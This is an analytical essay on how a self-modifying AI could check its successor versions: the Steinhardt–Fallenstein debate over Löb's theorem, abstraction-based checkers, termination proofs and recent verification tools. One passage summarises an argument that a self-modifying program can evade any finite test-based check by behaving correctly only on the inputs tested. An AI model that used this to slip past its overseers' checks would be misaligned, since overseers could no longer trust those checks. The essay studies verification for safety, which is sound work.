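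She then gave Yudkowsky's reason for thinking the program will need it. Suppose a first system builds a second, which builds a third, and so on to the millionth. The designers of the first cannot examine the design of the millionth, because a system far more intelligent than they are built it using principles they do not understand. They have to argue from how it came to exist: it is safe because its predecessor builds only safe systems, which is true because *its* predecessor builds only safe systems, and so on back to the first. The first system is not very intelligent either, so it has to be able to argue the same way.

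Steinhardt replied that he was not convinced he would use this sort of reasoning. He planned to discuss it with Christiano in person and left most of the technical points unanswered. The exchange did not settle whether the program's successors can replace the gate, and whether the program itself needs the argument may depend on that.

The argument draws on what MIRI calls the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. MIRI's *New report* (2015), introducing a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, explains that an agent must reason abstractly about smarter successors, because if it could predict their actions in detail, it would already be as smart as they are. For example, someone who writes a chess program that plays better than they do cannot predict its exact moves, but may have good reason to expect it to win.

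In the formal models, an agent follows the principle by proving only general statements about its successor's actions. For example, it might prove that the successor never starts its motors without a valid proof that the movement is good, but it would not prove which movement the successor will choose.

The principle counts against a gate that works out exactly what a successor will do. A finite abstraction leaves the details open (the checker in the tank example never calculates the actual water level), so the principle alone does not count against it. Fallenstein therefore also had to claim that no description of a much smarter successor could be both simple enough to check and informative enough to show that the successor is safe, unless it appealed to the quality of the successor's reasoning.

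She supported this by comparing two tasks. She saw verification tools as reasoning about the precise behaviour of a program, for example that a loop must end because a variable goes down by one each time and the loop stops at zero. But a self-improving AI creates a program that creates another, and some later program goes out into the world and looks for the best way to use whatever computing hardware it finds. She thought that showing the final program will not do something terrible requires arguing that each program reasons correctly about the next, and she did not see how Steinhardt's tools could be extended to do that. Her judgement is plausible, but it concerns a system nobody has built and does not prove that the tools must fail.

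### Confidence over billions of changes

Fallenstein also argued for using formal proof in the first place, because an AI may rewrite itself billions of times and even a small risk at each rewrite can add up. In the interview with MIRI, she calculated that a risk below one in 100 billion at each rewrite would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of success overall. Over a billion rewrites, such risks add up to at most one in a hundred.

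Steinhardt had proposed a martingale as a better starting point than mathematical logic. He described it as a random process whose failures are correlated, which can keep the total risk low over very long periods. For example, if each of a billion steps has a one per cent chance of failure, at least one failure is practically certain when the failures are independent, but the total risk is still one per cent when the steps either all fail or all succeed.

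Fallenstein accepted that this would allow somewhat larger risks at some steps, but she thought an AI would still need extreme confidence in most of its rewrites. Experiments could not provide it, she argued, because they cannot show how an early rewrite will turn out after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. Formal proof was the only method she knew of that gives such confidence about situations nobody can observe. A proof shows only how a program behaves on an ideal computer, so the AI would also need error correction and probabilistic reasoning to deal with faulty hardware.

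This is a good argument for proofs, but Steinhardt's finite abstraction produces proofs too. It supports the need for trust in future reasoning only when combined with the point that the first system cannot examine the design of its millionth successor. It also doesn't address the AI's assumptions about the outside world, whose chance of being wrong may be much higher than one in 100 billion.

### Human reasoning and simulation

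Steinhardt asked why an obstacle that does not stop people from predicting their own behaviour should stop an AI. One commenter answered that fairly reliable predictions are good enough only if a single failure does not ruin all the others. Steinhardt replied that people cope well with having been wrong, and that an agent that one wrong prediction could throw into disarray would probably not last long. The commenter said this was why a self-modifying AI needs much more reliable predictions. A person who mispredicts their behaviour in one situation can still be right on average, but a mistake about a change to the decision-making process affects every later situation.

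To find out where they disagreed, Fallenstein asked him to imagine a computer emulation of his own brain that tries to become superintelligent while keeping its values. The emulation would consider billions of mostly small changes and check each with careful human reasoning. She expected it to end up with very different values, stop working, or realise that it could not be confident enough and decline most of the changes. The only way she knew for a person to become confident enough was to use formally verified proofs.

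She did not accept ordinary life as evidence that people can do better. She told MIRI that people's values do change, and that the changes people can make to themselves are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. A self-improving AI would probably alter its design far more than evolution has altered the human brain in the last five million years.

Fallenstein then guessed that Steinhardt expected there to be a form of reasoning that is more like human thought than like logic, is not subject to Löb's theorem, and is still safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, with some hedges. Fallenstein could imagine such a thing but thought it unlikely, and asked how anyone would find it.

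Some later work partly supports Steinhardt. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that the probabilistic system of Christiano and his colleagues runs into a related paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever.

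Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky had assumed the need for logic instead of showing it. An agent could simulate its proposed successors and see what they do, as in the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's GOLEM design. It could also analyse the programs to find situations where the old and new versions behave differently, and sample situations at random if that failed. None of this requires the agent to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

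The Darwin Gödel Machine later similarly tested modified agents on benchmarks, so successors can be selected without running into the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. But testing gives much weaker assurance. Fallenstein had already pointed out in the interview that an AI cannot simulate what its successor will do with a solar system's resources if it lacks those resources itself. A successor may also behave well in every tested situation and badly in an untested one.

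### General provers and ready-made proofs

Steinhardt had said that one can run a program analyser on its own code like any other program and that nothing special happens. A commenter called JGWeissman did not dispute this. He thought such analysers avoid Löb's theorem because they are not general provers and never assert that their own proofs are sound.

His example was a library he had written that produces code for .NET, Microsoft's software platform, in which instructions pass values to each other through a stack. He wanted to be sure that each instruction finds the type of value it expects. His checker tracks the types that could be on the stack at every point, working out the possibilities after each instruction from those before it, and reports an error if an instruction might receive the wrong type. He had thought of this form of proof himself, and the checker only filled in the details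 for each program. He did not know how to write a program that would come up with such a form of proof on its own.

JGWeissman argued that an AI limited to forms of proof people had prepared in advance would have huge gaps in its abilities. A more capable AI would have to invent new ones and reason about itself as something that pursues goals. Without simulating all its future decisions, it should be able to conclude that they will probably serve its goals well, that more resources would help, and that damage to its record of those goals would be disastrous. If it tried to justify this by asserting that its own proofs are sound, it would run into Löb's theorem. People seem to reason generally and trust their own reasoning, but nobody understands this well enough to program it. He saw Christiano's work as a possible way to build an AI that could do the same.

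Steinhardt answered that real analysers were more powerful than JGWeissman supposed, citing a tool that approximates questions about programs in propositional logic. He also argued, while admitting that his logic was rusty, that Gödel's theorem is a stronger obstacle than Löb's, so anything that overcomes the first also overcomes the second. JGWeissman was inclined to agree but thought this irrelevant. Analysers cope with Gödel's theorem by sometimes returning "unsure", rather than overcoming it, and he saw no reason why coping with one theorem should mean coping with the other.

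JGWeissman was right that the success of existing analysers does not show how a general reasoner could trust itself. But Steinhardt's proposal needs an explanation of that only if the gate has to be a general reasoner, and JGWeissman did not describe a specific improvement that a system with ready-made forms of proof would miss.

### Concrete instances

Steinhardt's main complaint was still the lack of concrete examples. He said MIRI's arguments "start to look really fishy" when one thinks about particular systems, and that every example he knew from AI and verification supported the opposite conclusion. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he also disputed that AI researchers widely recognise reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem.

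Fallenstein could offer toy models in which an AI knows an exact logical description of its surroundings but still cannot reason as its designers would want. She admitted that she could not write down a real-world self-rewriting AI that runs into the obstacle, because nobody could write down any general AI. This explains why MIRI had no realistic example, but it does not resolve Steinhardt's doubt.

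She also conceded in the interview with MIRI that she did not expect a realistic AI to find proofs that its actions lead to good outcomes, since it would be uncertain about many things and would have to use probabilities. She thought there was a "decent chance" that the work on logic would still be useful, because similar paradoxes affect simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning. She called the research risky and accepted that it might be taking the wrong approach, but feared that too little time would be left if researchers waited until they understood how advanced AI would work.

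Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview, objected that formal verification scales badly and takes many hours of human labour. Fallenstein replied that an AI would not tire of the work, and that its designers might make its intuitions about why code works easy to turn into proofs. She still expected it to use some methods only because experience showed that they worked, for example in image processing, where it could recover from a mistake. She did not think relying on experience alone would be acceptable for the code that checks whether future rewrites keep the same goals.

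## What a conservative check gives up

A sound gate sometimes rejects a change that would have been an improvement, as it did with the policy of pouring 15 litres into the tank. Steinhardt accepted this loss and thought it was small. Its size depends on its cause. For safety properties, two blocks are always enough, even for a program with infinitely many states, so the loss does not come from using finitely many blocks.

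### Two blocks

Any program that never reaches a bad state has a two-block abstraction that shows it is safe, however many states the program has. One block, R, contains every state the program can reach, and the other, U, contains all the rest. The program starts in R. Any state that can follow a reachable state is itself reachable, so no edge leads from R to U. All the bad states are in U, so no abstract run reaches one.

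R can include states that the program never reaches. Jhala, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Predicate Abstraction for Program Verification*, call any set that contains all the reachable states an invariant. A set is an invariant if the program starts inside it and no step leaves it. Under the old policy, for example, a tank with less than 24 litres keeps less than 12, gains 10 from the program and at most 2 from the weather, and so has less than 24 again. The blocks "below 24 litres" and "24 litres or more" are therefore enough to prove that the tank never reaches 24 litres, even though the first block includes levels the tank never has, such as 1 litre. The block "below 20 litres" would not work, because a tank with 19 litres can rise to 21.5.

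R is hard to find. Its definition relies on the answer to the original question, and building it one step at a time may take infinitely many steps, as Jhala and colleagues note. A gate needs a description of R that it can write down and check.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a gate describes blocks in a language in which it can always determine whether a block contains the starting state, contains a bad state, or has a step leading out of it. If every safe program had a suitable block in this language, the gate could confirm any safe program by trying all the descriptions in turn, and it would never confirm an unsafe one. Rice's result about programs that never list the number 7 rules out such a procedure. So for any such language, some safe programs have a two-block proof that the gate cannot express.

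Often a suitable block is simple, and the hard part is noticing it. *A Unifying Approach for Control-Flow-Based Loop Abstraction* (Beyer, Lingsch Rosenfeld and Spiessl) gives the example of a program that sets x to 268,435,440, subtracts 2 until x is no longer above zero, and then asserts that x is even. An analyser that follows the loop has to step through more than 134 million iterations, but dividing the numbers into even and odd proves the assertion immediately. A cruder argument also works, because x cannot be negative in this program and so must be 0, which is even, when the loop ends. An analyser can find that argument without tracking how x changes, by replacing the whole loop with an instruction that gives x an arbitrary value and then discarding the cases in which the loop would continue.

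### Predicate abstraction

In 1997 Graf and Saidi showed, in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*, how a computer could build the abstraction from predicates that a user chooses. A predicate is a statement about the program's variables that is either true or false in each state, such as "x is less than 25". Two states are in the same block if every predicate has the same truth value in both.

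To find where a step can lead from a given block, their tool uses a theorem prover to check whether each predicate must be true after the step and whether it must be false. If the prover confirms neither, the abstraction allows both values. Sometimes both can really occur. At other times, one of the two claims has a proof that the prover failed to find, and the abstraction gains edges it should not have. These extra edges make the gate less precise, but it remains sound.

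An analyser may handle every operation as precisely as its blocks allow and still get a result that is less precise than it needs to be when it combines the operations. Reps and Thakur warn that a loss of precision at one point can cause a cascade of further losses throughout the program.

The difficulty of finding the edges depends on the program. For the tank, the question might be whether some level x from 20 to 30 and some weather d from −2 to 2 put 0.5x + 10 + d between 20 and 30. Solvers can settle any linear question like this. Most current tools use SMT solvers, which combine propositional logic with special procedures for arithmetic, arrays and other kinds of data. Graf recalls on her web page that there were none in 1997, so she and Saidi used PVS, a general theorem prover.

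No solver can decide every edge. One round of Steinhardt's program X calls chooseAction, and if chooseAction can be any function, the gate cannot always determine whether the round ends, let alone which block it leads to.

The number of blocks is a separate problem, because each new predicate can double it. Twenty predicates can produce as many as 1,048,576 blocks. Comparing two programs with abstractions of this size could involve about 1.1 trillion pairs of blocks, which would take almost 13 days at a million pairs a second.

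Real programs often reach only a small part of this space. Graf and Saidi tested their method on a Philips protocol for sending packets of messages over an unreliable channel with a limited number of retries. Their 19 predicates allow 524,288 combinations, but the resulting graph had only 475 states and 685 transitions. It took five hours to build on a workstation of the time. They used it to verify that the sender and receiver give their users consistent reports about each packet, for any packet size and retry limit. Earlier proofs had required people to supply strong auxiliary facts by hand, whereas this one took its predicates from conditions already written in the program and was otherwise automatic.

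### A false alarm in the tank

Suppose someone proposes pouring 17 litres into the tank in each step instead of 10:

old: x′ = 0.5x + 10 + d

new: x′ = 0.5x + 17 + d

As before, the tank starts with 5 litres and d lies between −2 and 2. The level settles between 16 and 24 litres under the old policy and between 30 and 38 under the new one, so the change is clearly an improvement. With blocks 10 litres wide, the checker still returns "unsure" because, as with 15-litre blocks, both tanks can stay in one block. Here that block is 20–30, from which the old policy leads to levels between 18 and 27 litres and the new one to levels between 25 and 34.

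Splitting the block at 25 litres changes the verdict:

| Present block | Next level, old policy | Edges, old policy | Next level, new policy | Edges, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 8–17 | 0–10, 10–20 | 15–24 | 10–20, 20–25 |
| 10–20 | 13–22 | 10–20, 20–25 | 20–29 | 20–25, 25–30 |
| 20–25 | 18–24.5 | 10–20, 20–25 | 25–31.5 | 25–30, 30–40 |
| 25–30 | not reachable | – | 27.5–34 | 25–30, 30–40 |
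| 30–40 | not reachable | – | 30–39 | 30–40 |

The old tank now never reaches 25 litres. Under the new policy, the only cycles are the self-loops at 25–30 and 30–40, so the new tank has at least 25 litres on every cycle. Every pair on a cycle is therefore good, so the checker approves the change.

The run that caused the alarm can actually happen. If the old tank always gets the best weather and the new one the worst, both stay between 20 and 30 litres from the third step on. The new tank is ahead the whole time, but the blocks were too wide to show this.

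A better choice of predicate avoids the problem altogether. Instead of a separate abstraction for each tank, the checker can use one for both, with blocks that depend on the difference between their levels. Let D be the new level minus the old. The leak halves D in each step, the new policy adds 7 litres to it, and different weather can take away at most 4:

D′ ≥ 0.5D + 3

Three blocks are now enough: "ahead", "level" and "behind", for D positive, zero and negative. The tanks start level. The only edge from either "level" or "ahead" leads to "ahead", so the new tank is ahead from the first step onward. With these blocks, the checker also approves the 15-litre policy, for which D′ ≥ 0.5D + 1, and every other policy that pours in more than 14 litres. With the earlier blocks, it could approve only policies between 22 and 30 litres. So a finite abstraction can approve all these improvements,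 and the narrower range came from tracking the two tanks' levels separately.

### Refinement and when it stops

A person can look at the tank and see that the difference matters. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes how a computer can improve the blocks by itself. The program takes its first set of blocks from the conditions in the code and checks the abstraction. If the check produces a counterexample, the program tests whether the real system can follow it. If so, the program reports an error to the user. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program uses it to find where the blocks are too coarse.

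Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstraction keeps red as one block and merges green and yellow into another, called "go". The claim that the light always turns red again fails in the abstraction, because "go" has an edge to itself (from green to yellow) that a run can follow forever. The real light can follow it only once before turning red. Splitting "go" into green and yellow removes the spurious run, so the claim can be proved.

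In general, a real run can follow a spurious one only as far as some block. The real run can arrive in some of that block's states, and the next step is possible from others, but no state is in both groups. Splitting the block to separate the two groups removes the spurious run. There are usually several ways to split it, and ideally the split adds as few blocks as possible. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding this split is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and they used a fast method that finds a reasonably good one.

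They tried it on a Fujitsu hardware design of about 10,000 lines that two existing versions of a model checker could not handle. After three refinements, their program found a subtle error in the design.

If a program's variables have finitely many values, splitting has to end, at the latest when every block contains a single state. With infinitely many states, it may go on forever. Consider a program with two counters, x and y, that both start at zero. It raises both by one as many times as it likes, then lowers both by one until x is zero. The claim to check is that y is then zero as well. Suppose the blocks record the exact value of each counter up to some limit k and merge everything above it. An abstract run can take both counters above k and then bring x down to zero while y stays above k, since a number above k may still be above k after it goes down by one. Such a spurious run exists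 for every k, so a refinement procedure that responds by raising k produces a new false alarm each time. Adding the single predicate x = y would prove the claim immediately.

Better procedures do find x = y, and researchers have worked largely on choosing predicates that rule out many spurious runs at once. But by Rice's theorem no procedure can always succeed, so a gate needs a time limit, after which it returns "unsure".

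Sometimes refinement ends with an abstraction that loses nothing. This happens when, for every edge from A to B, every state in A can step into B. The real program can then follow any abstract run from its present state, edge by edge, so no run is spurious. Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed in the early 1990s that timed automata always have such an abstraction. Timed automata are finite automata with clocks that all run at the same speed, which the automaton can reset and compare with whole numbers. If there is only one clock and the automaton never compares it with a number above 2, each state of the automaton needs only six blocks of clock readings: exactly 0, exactly 1, exactly 2, the two gaps between them, and everything above 2. For hybrid automata, whose variables can change at different and varying rates, reachability is undecidable in general. But a particular system outside the decidable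 classes can still be easy to check, as the leaky tank was despite its continuous level and random weather.

### Missed programs and missed behaviour

Fallenstein used a policy that runs the checker on itself to prove that Steinhardt's condition is undecidable, so a checker that is never wrong must sometimes return "unsure". She also gave two examples of what such a checker can still do. One is a table of the right answers for every policy whose code is shorter than some length L. This table always exists because it is finite, but no general method can fill it in for every L. The other searches for a ZFC proof that a policy is an improvement, and eventually approves every policy that has one.

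Her argument also limits the gate less than it seems to. When the checker returns "unsure" about the self-referring policy, that policy does what another policy, f, would have done. If the checker approves f, the program can install f directly and behave exactly the same way. The proof shows that the gate will miss some program, but it gives no example of useful behaviour that the gate must rule out.

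Such behaviour does exist for some properties. In the hydra game, the number of moves that a certain strategy needs to kill the hydra grows so fast that Peano arithmetic cannot prove termination for any program that calculates this number for every hydra. A gate limited to that theory would have to refuse every such program, although all of them finish. It is less clear whether any modification useful to a self-improving program is of this kind.

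### Can every check be evaded?

The conclusion of a recent argument, which has not been peer reviewed, is that a program that keeps modifying itself can evade any practical check forever. This is a far stronger claim than Fallenstein's. The argument concerns checks that run each new version on a finite set of inputs and judge it only by its outputs. Such a check is called faithful if it approves every version whose observed outputs are all correct. Anyone who knows which inputs the check will use can write, at every stage, a version that is correct on those inputs and wrong on all others. A faithful check approves all these versions, even though every one of them is unsafe.

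The proof is valid, and it shows a weakness of gates that rely on tests, including the benchmarks of the Darwin Gödel Machine. It doesn't show that such evasive versions are likely to come up. More importantly, it doesn't apply to sound checks, because no sound check is faithful in this sense. A check that approved a program based on finitely many outputs would also have to approve the evasive version that gives the same outputs, so it would not be sound.

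The tank's checker avoids this because it reads the code and covers every level in a block at once, so it cannot miss a fault at an untested level. A check that is not faithful must either approve nothing or reject some program whose observed behaviour was entirely correct. The tank's checker does reject such programs, but it is still useful because it approves many others, which is all that Steinhardt's proposal needs.

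Rice's theorem implies that if modifications can be of any kind, no procedure can tell in every case whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Some programs can still have a permanent guarantee even if they never stop changing. For example, a tank program might replace its policy after every step and pour in any amount from 10 to 30 litres, according to rules that nobody has examined. Its behaviour may never settle, but a tank with less than 70 litres always has less than 35 + 30 + 2 = 67 litres in the next step, so it will never overflow at 70. An abstraction with two blocks is enough to prove this for all future versions, provided the program cannot change the 30-litre limit.

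The undecidability theorem applies to a procedure that must classify every possible modification. A gate can restrict which modifications the program makes and reject any it cannot classify. Steinhardt and Fallenstein disagreed about whether a very capable system could still make the improvements it needs under such restrictions, and the theorem does not resolve their disagreement.

### Programs that always halt

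*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same theorem and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It describes a judge, a function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. No procedure can decide for every AI system whether all its outputs will pass. But designers can combine a few components and operations that they have proved acceptable into infinitely many systems that are acceptable too. The article, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*, by its own account restates established theorems in the context of AI and contributes no experiments.

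Its main proposal is that AI systems should be built so that they provably halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts. If its input has L bits, one could in principle run the judge on all 2^L inputs, so the question is decidable, but this method is far too slow. Melo and colleagues think it is more practical to check the finitely many regions into which such a network divides its inputs, which is similar to working with blocks.

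Loops can remove the guarantee that a program halts. A language model might never produce the marker that ends its text, so the software around it stops it after a fixed number of steps. If an agent calls the model repeatedly in its own loop, the whole system may run forever even though each call ends. A counter that forces the agent into a final state would restore the guarantee. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, in contrast to the 2^1,000,000 states of a megabit of memory. Calling 2^80 tractable is generous, since a computer that examined a billion cases a second would need about 38 million years to check that many. A gate would still need an abstraction, and with a good one the program doesn't have to halt. The tank program, for example, runs forever, but a few blocks are enough to check it.

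They also propose subtracting a cost from the system's utility that grows with time until it outweighs any possible reward:

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t)

Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is the cost of having run until time t. A system that maximises U will prefer to stop, but this guarantees halting only if the system maximises the utility its designers gave it. Whether an AI system pursues its specified objective is the question Melo and colleagues set out to answer. A step counter outside the system's control works without assuming that it does.

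The article's most useful idea for a gate may be a filter. The system computes an output, the judge checks it, and if the judge rejects it, the filter sends a harmless substitute. The combined system is then acceptable whatever the original system is like, as long as that system and the judge always finish. In the tank example, the filter could replace any amount above 30 litres with 30, and the proof that the tank never overflows would not require any knowledge of the policy.

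Filtering reduces what a conservative check gives up. If a policy would never pour in more than 30 litres, the filter never intervenes and the policy behaves exactly as before. If a safe policy comes back "unsure", the program could add the filter and propose the policy again, but it would then have to run the judge each time. The filter makes an unsafe policy safe but perhaps less useful.

The method requires a judge that can detect a bad output before it does harm, and at least one acceptable output for every input. Melo and colleagues regard the judge as the main practical difficulty, because someone has to express human values in a form that a program can apply. A filter also cannot enforce Steinhardt's condition that the new utility must eventually move ahead and stay there, because no single action violates that condition and so there is no point at which the judge could intervene.

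## Turning long-run utility into a finite question

Because a filter cannot enforce Steinhardt's condition, a gate has to prove it in advance. Finite abstractions can sometimes do this even when utility grows without limit. Pnueli's lecture *Verification of Progress Properties* (2008) gives the example of a program that starts with y = 0 and keeps adding one. Eventually y becomes positive and stays positive, a property with the same "eventually always" form as Steinhardt's condition. Dividing the values of y into three blocks (negative, zero and positive) is enough to prove this, because the only edge from "zero" leads to "positive" and the only edge from "positive" leads back to itself.

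The checker must also translate the claim into blocks, and it can make a mistake in doing so. Pnueli considers the false claim that y always stays between 0 and 10. The positive block contains 5, which fits the claim, and 11, which does not. A checker that accepted the block because some of its numbers fit would approve the false claim. The checker may therefore accept a block only if every state in it fits, as with the good pairs in the tank example.

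### A countdown that defeats every finite abstraction

Suppose a program receives a whole number n from outside, lowers n by one at each step, and earns a reward when n reaches zero. The program always earns the reward, but no finite abstraction can prove this for every n.

For any abstraction with k blocks, a countdown from n > k passes through more than k numbers before it reaches zero, so two of them, i and j, must share a block. The steps from i down to j then form a cycle in the abstraction, which an abstract run can repeat forever. If zero has a block to itself, this run never reaches zero. If zero shares its block with other numbers, entering the block does not show that the countdown has finished.

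Pnueli explains why choosing better blocks cannot help. The countdown has runs of every length but no infinite run. No finite automaton behaves like that, because a long enough run must revisit a state, and the automaton could then repeat that loop forever. In *Terminator*, Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) write that using ordinary abstraction to prove that a program ends is sound but "worthless in all but pathological cases", since merging states almost always introduces a loop.

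If n is known, n + 1 blocks are enough, one for each number. This soon becomes impractical, since a 64-bit counter would need about 18 quintillion blocks. The gate could also require a reward within a fixed number of steps, such as sixty, but it would then reject every longer job.

This is a serious gap for a self-modifying program. A policy that works on a task of unpredictable length and earns something at the end is a kind of countdown, so a gate that used only finite abstractions would return "unsure" for all such policies, however simple. An abstraction with two blocks can prove any true safety property, but there may be no finite abstraction that proves Steinhardt's own condition.

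### Ranking functions

The usual way to prove that a countdown ends is with a ranking function, which assigns each state a whole number, zero or above, that falls with every step until the program reaches its goal. The number cannot fall forever, so the program must reach the goal. In the countdown, the rank is the current number, x. A solver only has to confirm that x − 1 is less than x and not below zero whenever x is a positive whole number, which covers infinitely many states.

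*Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction* (Kesten and Pnueli, 2000) combined ranks with finite abstractions. It adds a variable to the program, called a progress monitor, that records whether the rank fell, rose or stayed the same in the last step. The monitor does not change what the program does. The checker also assumes that if the rank falls infinitely often, it rises infinitely often, which is true of every real run.

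With a monitor, the two blocks "zero" and "positive" are enough for the countdown. The abstraction still has an edge from "positive" to itself, but the monitor marks it as a fall. A run that followed this edge forever would contain infinitely many falls and no rises, so the checker can ignore it, and every other run reaches zero.

Choosing the rank can take some thought. In another of Pnueli's examples, each round of a loop subtracts 2 from y and then may add 1 back. If the rank is y, it can fall and rise in every round, so the rule does not exclude an endless loop. He therefore sets the rank to y + 1 between the two steps and to y at the start and end of the round. Starting from y = 10, the rank drops from 10 to 9 and ends the round at 8 or 9. It never rises, and it ends each round lower than it started.

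Kesten and Pnueli proved that their method is complete for all properties that temporal logic can express, meaning that if a program has such a property, some monitor and some finite abstraction can be used to prove it. This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because they proved only that a suitable pair exists. Pnueli constructs the pair from an existing proof of the property, which a gate would not normally have.

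The method can still make the search easier. For a program with one loop inside another, Pnueli gives a conventional ranking function that combines the two loop counters with several terms for the program's position in the code. His checker needs only the two counters and determines how to combine them. A program that writes its own successor may be well placed to supply such quantities, since it probably has some reason to expect the new code to finish.

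### Transition invariants

In 2004, Podelski and Rybalchenko, in *Transition Invariants*, found a way to avoid combining the counters at all. A ranking function compares each state with the next one. They compare it with every later state. A transition invariant is a relation that holds between each state the program can reach and every state that can come after it, however many steps later. A relation is well-founded if no infinite sequence of states has each state related to the next. For example, "x is a whole number, never below zero, and has fallen" is well-founded. They proved the following:

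A program always ends if and only if it has a transition invariant that is a union of finitely many well-founded relations.

*Transition Invariants Revisited* (Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2026) gives a program that shows why this helps. An outer loop lowers x by one until it reaches zero. For each value of x, an inner loop raises y from zero to x. The distance x − y falls during the inner loop, but it is not a ranking function for the whole program because it can rise again. For example, it is 1 when x is 3 and y is 2, and later it is 2 when x is 2 and y is 0. But whenever the program returns to the start of the inner loop, either x or x − y is lower than on the earlier visit. These two relations are enough to prove that the inner loop cannot keep the program running forever.

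To prove the theorem, suppose the program had an infinite run. For any two moments in the run, at least one of the relations holds between the earlier state and the later one, so we can label the pair with that relation. There are only finitely many labels, so by Ramsey's theorem some infinite set of moments has the same label on every pair. The states at those moments would then form an infinite chain under a single relation, which is impossible because the relation is well-founded.

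Comparing each state only with the next would not be enough. A blinking lamp goes from on to off or from off to on in every step. Neither change can happen twice in a row, so each relation is well-founded by itself, but the lamp blinks forever. Comparing states two steps apart reveals the problem, because a lamp that is on is on again two steps later, and neither relation includes that pair of states.

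Podelski and Rybalchenko extended the theorem to other eventualities. For Steinhardt's condition, the relations need to cover only pairs of moments at which the new program is not ahead. If the relations cover these pairs, only finitely many such moments can occur.

### Proving that device drivers return

*Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes Terminator, a tool developed at Microsoft Research that finds the relations automatically. Terminator starts with an empty list of relations and searches for two states, one reachable from the other, that no relation on the list covers. If there are none, the program always ends. Otherwise the search returns a path into a loop and once around it. Terminator then tries to find a ranking function for that path, which is much easier than finding one for the whole program. If it finds one, it adds the resulting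 relation to the list and searches again; if not, it reports a possible bug. An unhelpful relation on the list does no harm, because the proof needs only enough relations to cover every such pair of states.

Each search is a safety check. Terminator rewrites the program so that it can save a copy of its state at any moment and go to an error location if a later state is not properly related to the copy. An ordinary safety checker can then use predicate abstraction and refinement to determine whether the program ever reaches the error. Much of the proof therefore still relies on finite abstractions, but the checker uses them to test a proposed reason why the program ends rather than to show directly that it does.

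The researchers tested Terminator on 23 Windows device drivers, which let the operating system communicate with hardware. A driver has to return control when it has finished a request, or the device and perhaps the whole computer may stop responding. The drivers had between about 1,000 and 35,000 lines of code. Terminator found eight bugs that Windows developers confirmed, and raised 65 false alarms. It proved seven drivers free of such bugs. Checking a driver took between 5 seconds and 44 hours.

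Most false alarms came from loops that follow a chain of linked records in memory, because Terminator had no good way to measure how much of the chain was left. Cook and colleagues note that developers could usually recognise these alarms easily, but a gate without a human would have to treat all 65 as "unsure". Terminator completely cleared fewer than a third of the drivers.

Terminator found a real bug in a loop that reads data from a serial port until it has enough. If another driver reported success but delivered zero bytes, the loop made no progress and could run forever. Tests would reveal this bug only if they included a driver that behaved this way. The path that Terminator returned was 2,531 steps long.

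A similar bug, in a loop that converts a count of days since 1980 into a year, is believed to have frozen many of Microsoft's Zune music players at the end of 2008. The loop subtracts 365 or 366 days for each year that has passed, but if it reaches a leap year with exactly 366 days remaining, it subtracts nothing and repeats. Balakrishnan, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2009) analyze this loop in *Refining the Control Structure of Loops using Static Analysis*. They represent the possible sequences of iterations as a finite automaton, then use program analysis to remove the impossible ones. After an iteration that changes nothing, only the same kind of iteration can follow, so the loop cannot exit. A finite automaton can therefore expose this kind of failure, but another tool must confirm that the program can reach that iteration.

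A gate based on Terminator would also depend on its method being sound. Hurd's *Proof Pearl* formalises the analysis in higher-order logic and proves that if it succeeds, the program terminates. The proof covers the analysis but not the tool's code, so a bug could still lead to a wrong approval.

### Recent tools

*Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for checking claims of the form "eventually always q", such as Steinhardt's condition. The tool keeps lists of predicates and well-founded relations, and extends them when it finds a spurious counterexample. If the real program cannot follow the counterexample's path for some finite number of rounds, the tool adds predicates. If the program can go round any finite number of times but not forever, as in the countdown, the tool looks for a well-founded relation to explain why.

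The tool solved 613 of 835 test problems, with a limit of 20 minutes for each. It proved the claim in 480 cases and refuted it in 133. The best earlier tool solved 591, and together the two solved 647. The new tool failed to solve about 27 per cent of the problems, which gives a rough answer to Steinhardt's question about how often tools return "unsure". But the problems came from existing collections, and a self-modifying program might propose much harder or easier ones.

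Cimatti and colleagues also describe a simple true claim that their tool cannot prove. A loop subtracts 1 from x, adds 1, and subtracts 1 again, and it can start a new round only if x is positive. The loop must end because x falls by 1 each round. But the tool looks for any two moments that no relation covers, even within a single round, and the middle step raises x. Pnueli handled almost the same problem in 2008 by adjusting the rank halfway through the loop.

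A gate does not have to find the relations itself. Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld designed a standard format in which one tool can write a transition invariant and another can check it. They show how to convert ranking functions into this format, along with proofs from tools that reduce termination to a safety check. Eleven tools produced such files in a demonstration category of the 2026 software verification competition, and four checked them. In the researchers' own tests, independent checkers confirmed between 74 and 98 per cent of the files, depending on which tool produced them. With these files, some checkers also confirmed about 100 programs that the corresponding tool could not prove on its own.

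This resembles Steinhardt's suggestion that every proposed change should come with a proof. The proposer can find the transition invariant by any method, even guessing, because a sound checker rejects a wrong one. Beyer and colleagues similarly argue for independent checks because verification tools can contain bugs or use imprecise methods such as machine learning.

### Comparing two growing utilities

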